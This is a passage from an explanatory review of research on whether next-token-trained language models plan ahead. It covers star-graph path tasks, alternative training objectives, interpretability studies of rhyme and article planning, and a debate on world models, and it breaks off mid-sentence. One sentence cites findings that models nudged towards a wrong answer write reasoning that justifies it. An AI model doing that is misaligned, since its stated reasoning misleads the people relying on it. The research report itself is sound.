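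During training, the model predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in its input:

| Correct nodes already shown | Next node | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | Tracing the arm back from 29 |
| 10, 88 | 14 | The connection 88 → 14 |
| 10, 88, 14 | 70 | The connection 14 → 70 |
| 10, 88, 14, 70 | 29 | The connection 70 → 29, or copying the goal |

Only the first choice requires lookahead. A model that guesses among the five arms and then looks up one connection at a time has a loss of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, on the first node and zero on the others, while a model that traces the arm back has zero loss on every node. Log loss therefore favours lookahead here, and the input contains every fact the model needs. But once the model has learned to look up connections, only the first node in each example still provides feedback.

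Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. When the model writes its own answer, it isn't given the correct first node, so it picks an arm at random, follows it to the end and reaches the goal one time in five.

The experiments used 200,000 training examples for each shape of graph and tested the models on new examples of the same shape. On graphs like the one above, a small transformer scored 19.1%, a pretrained GPT-2 Large 19.4%, and Mamba 20.2%. Unlike the two transformers, Mamba carries a compressed memory forward instead of looking back over the whole text. On graphs with two arms, all three scored between 48% and 50%. They had fitted the training answers perfectly, so they must have memorised the first nodes without learning how to find them. Training the models that needed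 less compute for up to 500 passes through the data did not help.

To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan put the first node of a random arm into the models' input. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end in 96 to 100% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. In another test, when given the correct first node, the small transformer almost always completed the path, even when it was 40 nodes long.

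This rules out compounding error as the main cause. LeCun's argument concerns small errors that add up over a long answer, whereas here the model makes one large error at the start, and a longer path does not make that error more likely. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a program that checks answers and backtracks can repair accumulated errors but cannot extract a plan the model never learned. With five arms, such a program could find the right one by trying them all, but this would not require the model to plan.

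### Four ways to train the same network

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to write only the first node, to write the whole path with the earlier nodes hidden, and to write the path backward from the goal. These are the percentages of correct answers for paths of five nodes:

| Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with correct earlier nodes shown | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
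| First node only | 50.2 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Whole path, with earlier nodes hidden | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Path written backward | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Writing the path backward turns every step into a simple lookup, so success at this task does not show that the network can look ahead. Hiding the earlier nodes is a better test because the network has to work out the whole path internally before writing the first node. During this training, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it worked backward. But the method is fragile, as the small transformer learned only the easiest graph this way and Mamba learned none.

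The model still fails when it has to write only the first node, even though there are no later nodes to look up. Removing the shortcut is therefore not enough. The model also needs feedback on the later nodes, in a form that the shortcut cannot satisfy.

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain this as a search problem. Suppose the network could learn any of ten operations at each of the three steps back from 29 to 88. If the learner gets feedback only on the final result, and one wrong operation makes that feedback useless, it may have to try 10³ = 1,000 combinations. With feedback after each step, it needs at most 30 trials. But they acknowledge that every step here uses the same operation, so a learner that reused it would need only ten trials.

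The size of this search can't be the whole explanation, because next-token training also fails when only one node lies between the start and the goal. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) reports an accuracy of 33.8% on such graphs with three arms, which is again about chance.

### The missing easier problems

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) attributes the failure to a lack of easier versions of the problem. Finding 88 takes three steps back from the goal, while finding 14 takes two and finding 70 takes one. A model could learn to take one step back, then two, then three. But teacher forcing shows the model 88 before it has to predict 14, so it can follow the connection from 88 instead of working back from the goal. Frydenlund calls this supervision "adulterated" because extra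 information in the input spoils the feedback from the targets.

To rule out a shortage of data, Frydenlund trained small transformers on a stream of 100 million newly generated examples. Standard training still failed, even on a graph with nine nodes. Each of the following changes made at least some small graphs learnable:

- hiding some of the earlier nodes during training, or replacing them with random ones
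- choosing the goal from anywhere along the arm, so that it is sometimes only a step or two from the start
- mixing graphs with short and long arms
- training on trees, where an arm can branch again, and then testing on stars

Neither moving the goal nor mixing the lengths removes teacher forcing or the shortcut. The model can still look up the later nodes, but it also learns to choose the right arm, because some examples require only one or two steps back. So the shortcut prevents the model from learning lookahead only when the training data lack easier examples to learn it from.

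These remedies worked less well as the graphs grew, and none was reliable across the full range of 2 to 5 arms and 5 to 15 nodes per path. They also depend on details of the setup. Under conditions close to the original, choosing the goal at random succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

Frydenlund also asked models to begin by listing the first and last node of every arm, which requires following connections but not choosing between arms. The models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could often name one end of an arm but not the other. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in following a chain of connections internally, not in planning. Choosing a first step by where it leads is still planning, but if Frydenlund is right, the same difficulty could arise in any task that needs several internal lookups before the first word of the answer.

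### Predicting several later tokens

Multi-token prediction adds output layers, called heads, that predict tokens further ahead. With K extra heads and a weight λ, the loss is

next-token loss + (λ/K) · Σ over k from 1 to K of the loss on the token k places after the next one

After reading only the start node, 10, the model now has to predict both 88 and 14. It can't find 14 by looking up the connection from 88, because 88 is not yet in its input. After training, the model can run without the extra heads and write one token at a time as usual.

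In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on graphs with two arms and paths of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% for every amount of data and every model size they tried. With one extra prediction head and 500,000 examples, it reached 100%.

A proof for a simplified two-layer transformer and a path of three nodes explains the difference. The first layer must find the goal, and the second must find the node that leads to it. In next-token training, feedback reaches the first layer only through the second, so neither layer gets a clear signal until the other works. The extra head has to output the goal directly from the first layer, which trains that layer separately. An eight-layer transformer trained on five-arm graphs showed similar attention patterns.

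Huang and colleagues also used binary trees, in which the path branches at every node before the goal, so the model cannot look up the next node from the previous one. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn this task and improved with more data and larger sizes, though multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. This fits Frydenlund's account, since each choice along the path is a shorter version of the one before.

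### Other targets, compared on the same graphs

Zuhri and colleagues argue that predicting the exact token several places ahead is too difficult to be a good training target. Their alternative, token-order prediction, trains an additional head to rank tokens by how soon they appear. A token that next appears d places ahead, within a window of W places, gets a score of W − d, and the training program converts these scores into target weights. With a window of four places, the target weights after 10 are 64% for 88, 24% for 14, 9% for 70 and 3% for 29. The model therefore gets some credit for picking out any node on the correct arm.

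They trained small transformers with each method on the same 300,000 examples per graph. "DeepSeek-style" prediction passes information from one head to the next, and the number of tokens includes the next one. Accuracy in percent was:

| Training | 3 arms, 3 nodes | 3 arms, 5 nodes | 5 arms, 3 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
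| Four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Two tokens, DeepSeek-style | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Four tokens, DeepSeek-style | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the largest graph, the model trained to predict four tokens did no better than guessing an arm. The model trained on next-token prediction scored far below the 20% that the shortcut alone would give, so it had not even learned to follow an arm to its end. Lookahead therefore doesn't explain all of the nearly 100-point gap in the last column.

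Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed the training text but kept the network and the ordinary next-token loss. In half of the examples, they inserted some later nodes between two special markers, before the first choice. A path might read 10, [70], 88, 14, 70, 29. On graphs with five-node paths, Llama-3.2-1B trained on ordinary text scored 50% with two arms, 20% with five and 5% with 20. Trained with the inserted nodes, it scored 100% on all three, even when it wrote the answer without first stating a later node.

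Longer paths were harder. On graphs with two arms and ten-node paths, the model still scored about 50% when it answered directly. The version trained on randomly chosen stretches of the path scored 91% when it first wrote its own goal between the markers.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) introduce next-latent prediction, which trains a small additional network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its present state and the next token. The small network has no access to the list of connections, so it can predict correctly only if the state at the start node already contains information about the rest of the path. Teoh and colleagues proved that if both the next-token and next-state predictions are perfect, each state contains everything in the earlier text that is relevant to predicting the future.

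In the original setup with 200,000 examples, this method solved close to 100% of graphs of three shapes: two arms with ten-node paths, five arms with five-node paths, and seven arms with seven-node paths. Multi-token prediction did not solve all three, even though its heads predicted far enough ahead to reach the goal. The Belief State Transformer, which reads the text forward from the beginning and backward from the end, solved the first two shapes but began to fail on the largest.

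Another option is to train a model to fill in hidden tokens in any order. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models trained this way reliably solve the task. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds, can solve graphs with five arms, but only some of eight otherwise identical runs succeeded, while others made no progress.

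### Supervision and architecture

The clearest evidence that the supervision causes the failure comes from experiments that change the supervision but not the network that produces the answer. These include token-order training, inserted goals, and Frydenlund's changes to the graphs. Mamba's failure under standard training also suggests that the supervision is at fault, but it is weaker evidence because two architectures could share a limitation.

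The architecture still affects how hard the task is. A transformer of this kind can use only earlier text when it processes a connection, so it has to combine 14 → 70 and 88 → 14 differently depending on which comes first in the list. Frydenlund found that small models could learn the standard task when each arm's connections appeared in order from the start, even if connections from other arms came between them. Inserted goals also helped Mamba less than Llama. Mamba reached 100% with two arms and five-node paths, but stayed at 5% with 20 arms, where Llama-3.2-1B scored 100%.

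Model size may also matter. Thankaraj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with ordinary next-token training, and it scored 100% on graphs with two or five arms and five-node paths. It remained at chance with 20 arms or ten-node paths, but solved those too after training with inserted goals. Llama was already pretrained on a large amount of text, so this result does not show whether its size or its pretraining made the difference.

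### From star graphs to ordinary text

Star-graph examples teach unusually little about lookahead. They all have the same shape, the node numbers mean nothing, and only one choice is difficult. Ordinary text contains problems of many lengths, and writers often state a goal before describing how to reach it, much like the inserted goals. Frydenlund therefore warns against treating the task as a stand-in for planning in general. Bachmann and Nagarajan also say it is unclear whether their result extends to ordinary text.

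Some other tasks show the same pattern. In 3-SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, and it may need to work out the whole solution before writing the first value. Huang and colleagues found that predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the same change raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. In a different version of Countdown, Teoh and colleagues found that next-latent prediction raised accuracy from 33.1% to as much as 58.7%.

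On standard language tests, the gains are much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy was 58.8% with next-token training and 59.2% with the best version of next-latent prediction. Zuhri and colleagues found that token-order prediction beat next-token training on seven of nine language tests for 7-billion-parameter models. The largest gain, from 24.3% to 30.9%, was on trivia questions, which mainly test recall. Results on two mathematics tests were mixed.

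Bachmann and Nagarajan also suggested that next-token training might produce stories with contrived endings. A good writer plans a plot twist before writing the events that lead up to it, but a model that has already seen those events can predict the twist without learning to plan it. Thankaraj and colleagues' results on short children's stories offer little support for this suggestion. When no goal was stated, GPT-4 as judge preferred stories from the model trained with inserted goals 40% of the time and stories from the model trained on ordinary next-token prediction 60% of the time. Training with inserted goals did make it easier to steer a story towards a chosen event.

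Developers now use multi-token prediction in many large models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. This is not in itself evidence that next-token training fails to teach planning, because the extra heads also make generation faster by drafting tokens for the main model to check. According to Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, the usual way of training these heads can even interfere with next-token learning. Let p be an extra head's forecast of a later token, q the model's own forecast once it has read everything before that token, and x the token that occurred. The training signal is proportional to

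p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The difference p − q moves the extra head towards the better-informed forecast. In ordinary text, q − x is mostly noise, because x is usually only one of several plausible continuations. When Teoh removed this noise from the updates to the main network, next-token predictions improved at every size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On a star graph, the noise disappears once the model has learned the shortcut, because 14 is certain after 88. Multi-token prediction may therefore help more on star graphs than on ordinary text.

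A model that can write out its reasoning may not need the hidden lookups. It can list the path backward from the goal, one connection at a time, and then reverse the list. Frydenlund's models learned this easily when the training examples showed the backward list, but they did not discover the backward order when they could list the arm's nodes in any order before answering.

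## How far next-token predictors look ahead

A model that continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. "An" is right only because "accountant" is likely to come next. Log loss scores one token at a time, but predicting a token well can require information about later ones. The path-star failures show that training does not always produce this kind of lookahead, but they do not show what a perfect next-token predictor would do or what models trained on ordinary text have learned.

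### What exact next-token probabilities contain

The exact probability of "an" is the total probability of all continuations that begin with "an". A perfect predictor must get this total right for every possible next token. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that this amounts to solving an equation from reinforcement learning.

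They start with a model that scores whole sequences and makes each sequence's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The score is a sum of contributions r(s, y), one for each token y and the text s before it. A next-token model gives every sequence the same probability as this model if its own scores, q, satisfy

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(sy)

V(s) = log Σ over y of exp q(s, y)

where sy is the text s with the token y added, and V is zero once the sequence has ended. The probability of y after s is exp(q(s, y) − V(s)).

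This is a soft Bellman equation. In an ordinary Bellman equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. The soft version replaces the value of the best continuation with the logarithm of a sum over all continuations, so every continuation contributes to the action's value.

Suppose there are four possible sequences, AA, AB, BA and BB, with weights of 4, 4, 9 and 1. Each weight is the exponential of the sequence's score, and the whole score belongs to the second token, so a model that ignored the future would have no reason to prefer either first token. The equation works backward from the second token, giving a V of log(4 + 4) after A and log(9 + 1) after B. The first token is therefore A with probability 8/18, or 44%, and B with probability 10/18, or 56%.

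The sum can favour a first token that does not begin the most probable sequence. If BA had weight 6, it would still be the most probable sequence, but A would be the more probable first token, with probability 8/15 against 7/15 for B.

When a model learns from records, a sequence's weight is how often it occurs in them. The model looks ahead only over what the data contain, and the equation gives a sequence no extra weight for its consequences. If AB were the only one of the four sequences with a good outcome, a perfect predictor would still begin with B 56% of the time. Blondel and colleagues point out that the same equation describes the best policy of an agent that receives r as a reward, plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A predictor and a goal-directed agent can thus do the same calculation using different scores.

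The proof assumes that the model can store a separate score for every possible text and next token. Computing those scores directly is infeasible for real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token continuations. Training on recorded text avoids this calculation because log loss is lowest when the scores are right, however the network computes them. But the network still has to estimate a sum over possible continuations from the preceding text alone. Blondel and colleagues show that a transformer can approximate the scores as closely as desired, though its width must grow with the vocabulary.

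They conclude that teacher forcing fails because the lowest loss is hard to reach, and that the objective is sound. The star graph task is consistent with this, since reaching the lowest loss on it requires lookahead. The theorem describes a perfectly trained model, but doesn't establish whether a real network will reach that point.

### How later losses shape earlier computation

At each position in a text, a transformer computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers that later positions can use. The loss on "accountant" can therefore train the network to compute the profession already at "is". Under teacher forcing, that loss does not reward the choice of "an", but once the hidden state contains the profession, the loss on "an" trains the network to use it.

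Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways for hidden states to become useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes something that does not help with the next token because it will help with a later one. In what they call breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the next token also happens to help later. To tell these apart, they trained some models with the gradient blocked, so that the loss on a token could not change how the model processed earlier positions.

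The first experiment used a task that requires pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x, and the correct output is usually x, but sometimes it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions. A small network can't compute ten sines at once, so it does better if it has computed each one in advance. When the sum was the correct output 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for blocked training and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Probes could recover the sine for each number from the ordinary model's hidden state at that number's position.

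The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A model with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million parameters reached a cross-entropy of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with blocked training. A model that could not use earlier positions at all scored 5.33, so the blocked model kept 94% of the benefit of context. Most of what these small models pass forward is therefore breadcrumbs, meaning information computed for the current prediction that also helps with later ones.

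When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. They started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so this experiment measures what a model loses when pre-caching is discouraged, rather than what it would learn without it. All the models in the study learned from next-token prediction alone, so pre-caching requires no other kind of training. But pre-caching is weaker than planning, because a network may prepare information for a later prediction without that information affecting the words in between.

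### The rabbit and the carrot

Rhyme can be used to test whether a model's plan for a later word changes the words leading up to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had broken down its internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

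When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison to a rabbit and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected features for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green", even though it didn't rhyme. Across 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time.

The main evidence of planning is that suppressing "rabbit" at the line break also changes the words before the rhyme. If the model picked a rhyme only when it reached the last word, "like a starving" should stay intact. Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that the evidence is a few examples from one closed model and that outsiders can't reproduce it.

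### Articles, verbs and couplets in Qwen-3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning as requiring both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it needs no plan to write "is".

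Five instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were tested on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. About 23% of the nouns required "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4-billion and 8-billion models sometimes wrote "an" where it was needed, and the 14-billion model did so in more than 80% of those cases.

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the planned noun and were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five when a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which a model can get right by default. When they changed the noun features but held all other features fixed, most of the effect disappeared, so the features for a noun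 like "accountant" act mainly through intermediate features that promote "an".

A second task makes it less plausible that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. The model reads that there were five dogs and four left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is", because one dog remains. Models below 8 billion parameters mostly wrote "are" but still gave the correct number, in phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb.

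Success also depended on the language. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, even the best model wrote "la" in at most 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the noun features had little effect. Chinese has measure words that depend on the noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing one planned noun's features with another's produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases for the smallest model and 52% for the largest.

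The results for couplets were mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of having planned the rhyme when it began the second line. Features that signal that a line is about to end made it attend to the last word of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features early in the line, the larger models produced the rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

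When the rhyme features at the end of the first line were replaced with those for a different rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. The words in the middle of the next line also changed more than they would from random sampling alone. But these changed words did not prepare for the new rhyme, because a model steered towards that rhyme was no more likely to produce it after them than after the original words.

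### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick", and took the difference. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the hidden state at a single token steered the model from one rhyme to the other.

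Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the target rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. In one example, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme by removing the first line and the final word, then having the model supply a new final word. For instance, after "And stood for years, enduring every", "trick" is a natural ending even for a reader who doesn't know that the line should rhyme with "brick". All models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. They produced the new rhyme from lines written under steering at nearly the same rate as they produced the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

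Steering the answer from a noun like "eye" towards one like "heart" also made all 23 models write "an" less often and "a" more often. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present from 1 billion parameters upwards, though weaker in smaller models.

### Reading information and replacing it

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes the information in a hidden state from the information the model uses. A probe can show only that the information is there. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it, by copying a hidden state from one run into another. If a state from a poem about "fear" makes a poem about "fright" rhyme with "fear", the model was using the information in that state.

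Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break much better than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Patching gave a different picture. This is how often the rhyme changed when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at all layers:

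| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, patching stopped working at the last word and began working at the line break. Five attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, accounted for about 90% of the effect. In the other models, the probe detected information that had little or no influence on the rhyme.

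The patching experiments used only five pairs of poems, but the contrast is too large to be due to sampling chance. Steering gave the same pattern for the largest model in each family. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect in only two of their models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

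In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later token and suppressing it removed that token, changed the next token and changed at least one token in between. No feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only at the final step, so the model seems to have improvised.

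| Study | Test of planning for rhymes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers | Does changing a feature at the line break change the whole line? | Yes, in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Do the changed words make the new rhyme easier to reach? | Mostly no, up to 14 billion parameters |
| Maar and colleagues | Do the line's own words point to the intended rhyme? | Yes, more than chance in all 23 models |
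| Ma and Rui | Does the rhyme depend on the hidden state at the line break? | Only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Does one feature control the next word, a later word and the rhyme? | No, in Gemma-2-2B |

Much of the disagreement comes from interventions on the last word of the first line. Changing the hidden state of "fright" so that it resembles "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should then produce a different rhyme, even if it uses that word only when it generates the rhyme. A successful intervention there therefore doesn't show whether the model planned the rhyme in advance.

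The words in between can give clues to the rhyme, but the two large studies tested this differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the remaining words were the only clue. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model, which gave it another source for the rhyme and may have hidden a small contribution from the words. Their test was also stricter, because the new words had to prepare for the rhyme better than the old ones did.

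Shared subject matter could also explain Maar and colleagues' result. Lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" tend to share a subject as well as a sound. A steering direction computed from such lines may push the second line towards that subject, and a line about light is more likely to end with "light" even if the model had not chosen a rhyme beforehand.

Ma and Rui's near-zero results for Qwen3 and Llama-3 rule out a plan stored at the line break, but not one formed a few words before the rhyme. A model that stores nothing useful at the line break can still attend to the last word of the first line while it writes the second. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to both the line break and that last word throughout the second line, but affect the choice of words only at certain points, usually towards the end. In four examples, copying just these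 heads' activity from a steered run reproduced 59 to 93% of the steering effect on the choice of the next token.

### The length of the horizon

Most of the positive evidence also covers a distance of a few words. Hanna and Ameisen found that, in some couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features while the model continued children's stories, it sometimes adjusted the wording before the target word, as in "She saw a cat in the night". At best, about 10% of the continuations were coherent, contained the word and had wording that led up to it.

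How far ahead a next-token predictor looks depends on what the text requires. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary text, but they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break, the probes did far better.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models trained on artificial data. It compresses a model's internal activity before the first output into a short code, then measures how much information the code contains about later outputs. For text from a formal grammar, this information fell off within a few tokens. For a path-finding task, it stayed high for later tokens under both next-token and multi-token training. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to look further ahead when the task requires it, although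 it sometimes fails to, as in the path-star task.

These measurements show what information a hidden state contains, but the model may not be using it. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of the four most common animals the model would name. But when the researchers replaced all the hidden states at that position with those from another prompt, the model switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. This was also true of the Qwen-3 models they tested. The sentences also gave little sign of preparation, since "small" and "curious" can describe any animal.

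### Early commitments that misfire

A model can also plan for the wrong thing. Nainani and colleagues applied their test for planning to Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified. In one planning case, where the task was to sort pairs by their second element, the model wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was already planning to write the "1" that selects this element. When they suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

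The base version, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, the program had to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula contains the factor n + 2. The base model had features for this "2" but also for a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it produced the wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to produce the correct one. In another task, the program had to form the largest number from a list of digits. The tuned model planned to sort the digits, whereas the base model worked toward using the function "max" and never sorted them.

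Claude 3.5 Haiku also held two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", at once, but either would have completed the rhyme. Having several candidates becomes a problem when only one is right and an early word commits the model to another.

The early word can also change the content that follows. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the wrong verb in the sentence about the remaining animals. Small models still wrote the correct number. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were much less accurate, and after a wrong "is" they tended to write "1", whatever the correct answer was. Their greater sensitivity to grammar helps them choose the right verb, but it also made a wrong verb more damaging. After a wrong article, the best models still wrote the planned noun 30 to 40% of the time.

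Longer responses may contain the same kind of commitment. Maar and colleagues cite findings that models nudged towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that justifies it. They interpret this as planning, because the model must have represented the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

### Base models and further training

Many of these models had further training after next-token prediction, so the results are limited evidence about next-token prediction itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained to be an assistant, so its planning of the word "rabbit" can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone. Hanna and Ameisen's analyses of features also used instruction-tuned models, and Ma and Rui do not state which versions they tested.

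Base models show some lookahead. Maar and colleagues tested the base version of every model except Qwen3 32B, which had none available. Steering also changed the base models' rhymes and articles, though tuned versions generally rhymed better and scored higher on planning. Steering at the line break worked in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so further training did not create that mechanism.

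Hanna and Ameisen compared the behaviour of base and tuned Qwen-3 models, but not their features. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were better at writing "an" where it was needed. Only the tuned models became reliable at choosing "is" for one remaining animal. They attribute these differences to the data, since the article task resembles ordinary text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

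Nainani and colleagues found planning features in the base model as well as the tuned one, so they conclude that tuning refines planning instead of creating it. But their comparison exaggerates the benefit of tuning because they selected tasks that the tuned model had solved, which guaranteed it a score of 100%.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the later word and also learn how each kind of earlier word depends on it, and it can usually reduce the loss in easier ways first. Teacher forcing may further reduce how much training rewards planning, as on the star graph, because it supplies "an" even when the model fails to predict it. In these studies, the larger models generally planned more. The largest open model had 70 billion parameters, so the much larger models of late 2026 may look further ahead.

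## Whether records of other people's actions teach what actions cause

A model that plans ahead for the word "rabbit" is anticipating text that it will write itself. An agent that runs a command or prescribes a drug also has to predict how its environment will respond. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to do this from records of other people's actions.

### Sutton, Patel, Sutskever and LeCun

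In the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a model has to build a world model to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton replied that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they have no goal. When Patel proposed next-token prediction as the goal, Sutton replied, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." He also said that nothing surprises a language model in a meaningful sense, because an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change it.

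Patel answered that a model will forecast a user's reply if asked, and that a model working on a maths problem may notice that its approach is failing and start again. Sutton was not persuaded and held that the next token is the model's action, not the world's response. That is true in a conversation, where the model writes only its own side. But in pretraining, the model predicts both sides of a recorded conversation, including the reply to each remark.

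Sutton repeated his point about surprise in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, stressing that a model's weights never change while people use it. Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, granted that new context changes the model's state and therefore its next prediction. They disagree with Patel about whether this adaptation, which is lost when the context is gone, is an adequate substitute for learning.

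In his follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel conceded that developers do not specifically train language models to predict how their actions will affect the world. But he thought Sutton was defining a world model by the process that should produce it rather than by what it can do. He also called imitation a form of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. This describes the scoring fairly, but the model's guess does not affect the next context, which comes from the record. His stronger argument is that human text gives models a starting point from which reinforcement learning could teach them to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thinks it could not have done from scratch. Sutton had already replied that mathematics is a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of a step, while an agent has to learn the consequences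 of an action in the physical world.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument for the other side when he spoke to Patel in 2023. He said that to predict text well enough, a model has to understand the reality that produced it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it. The model could then estimate what a person with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists. This relies on extrapolation, as does asking a Decision Transformer for a higher return than any in its data.

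LeCun wants agents to plan with a world model that takes actions as inputs. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports his view that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that learning to do so will require video, audio and scientific data as well as text. The report describes no test of that claim. LeCun and Sutton each have a company built on their own approach.

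These claims concern different things:

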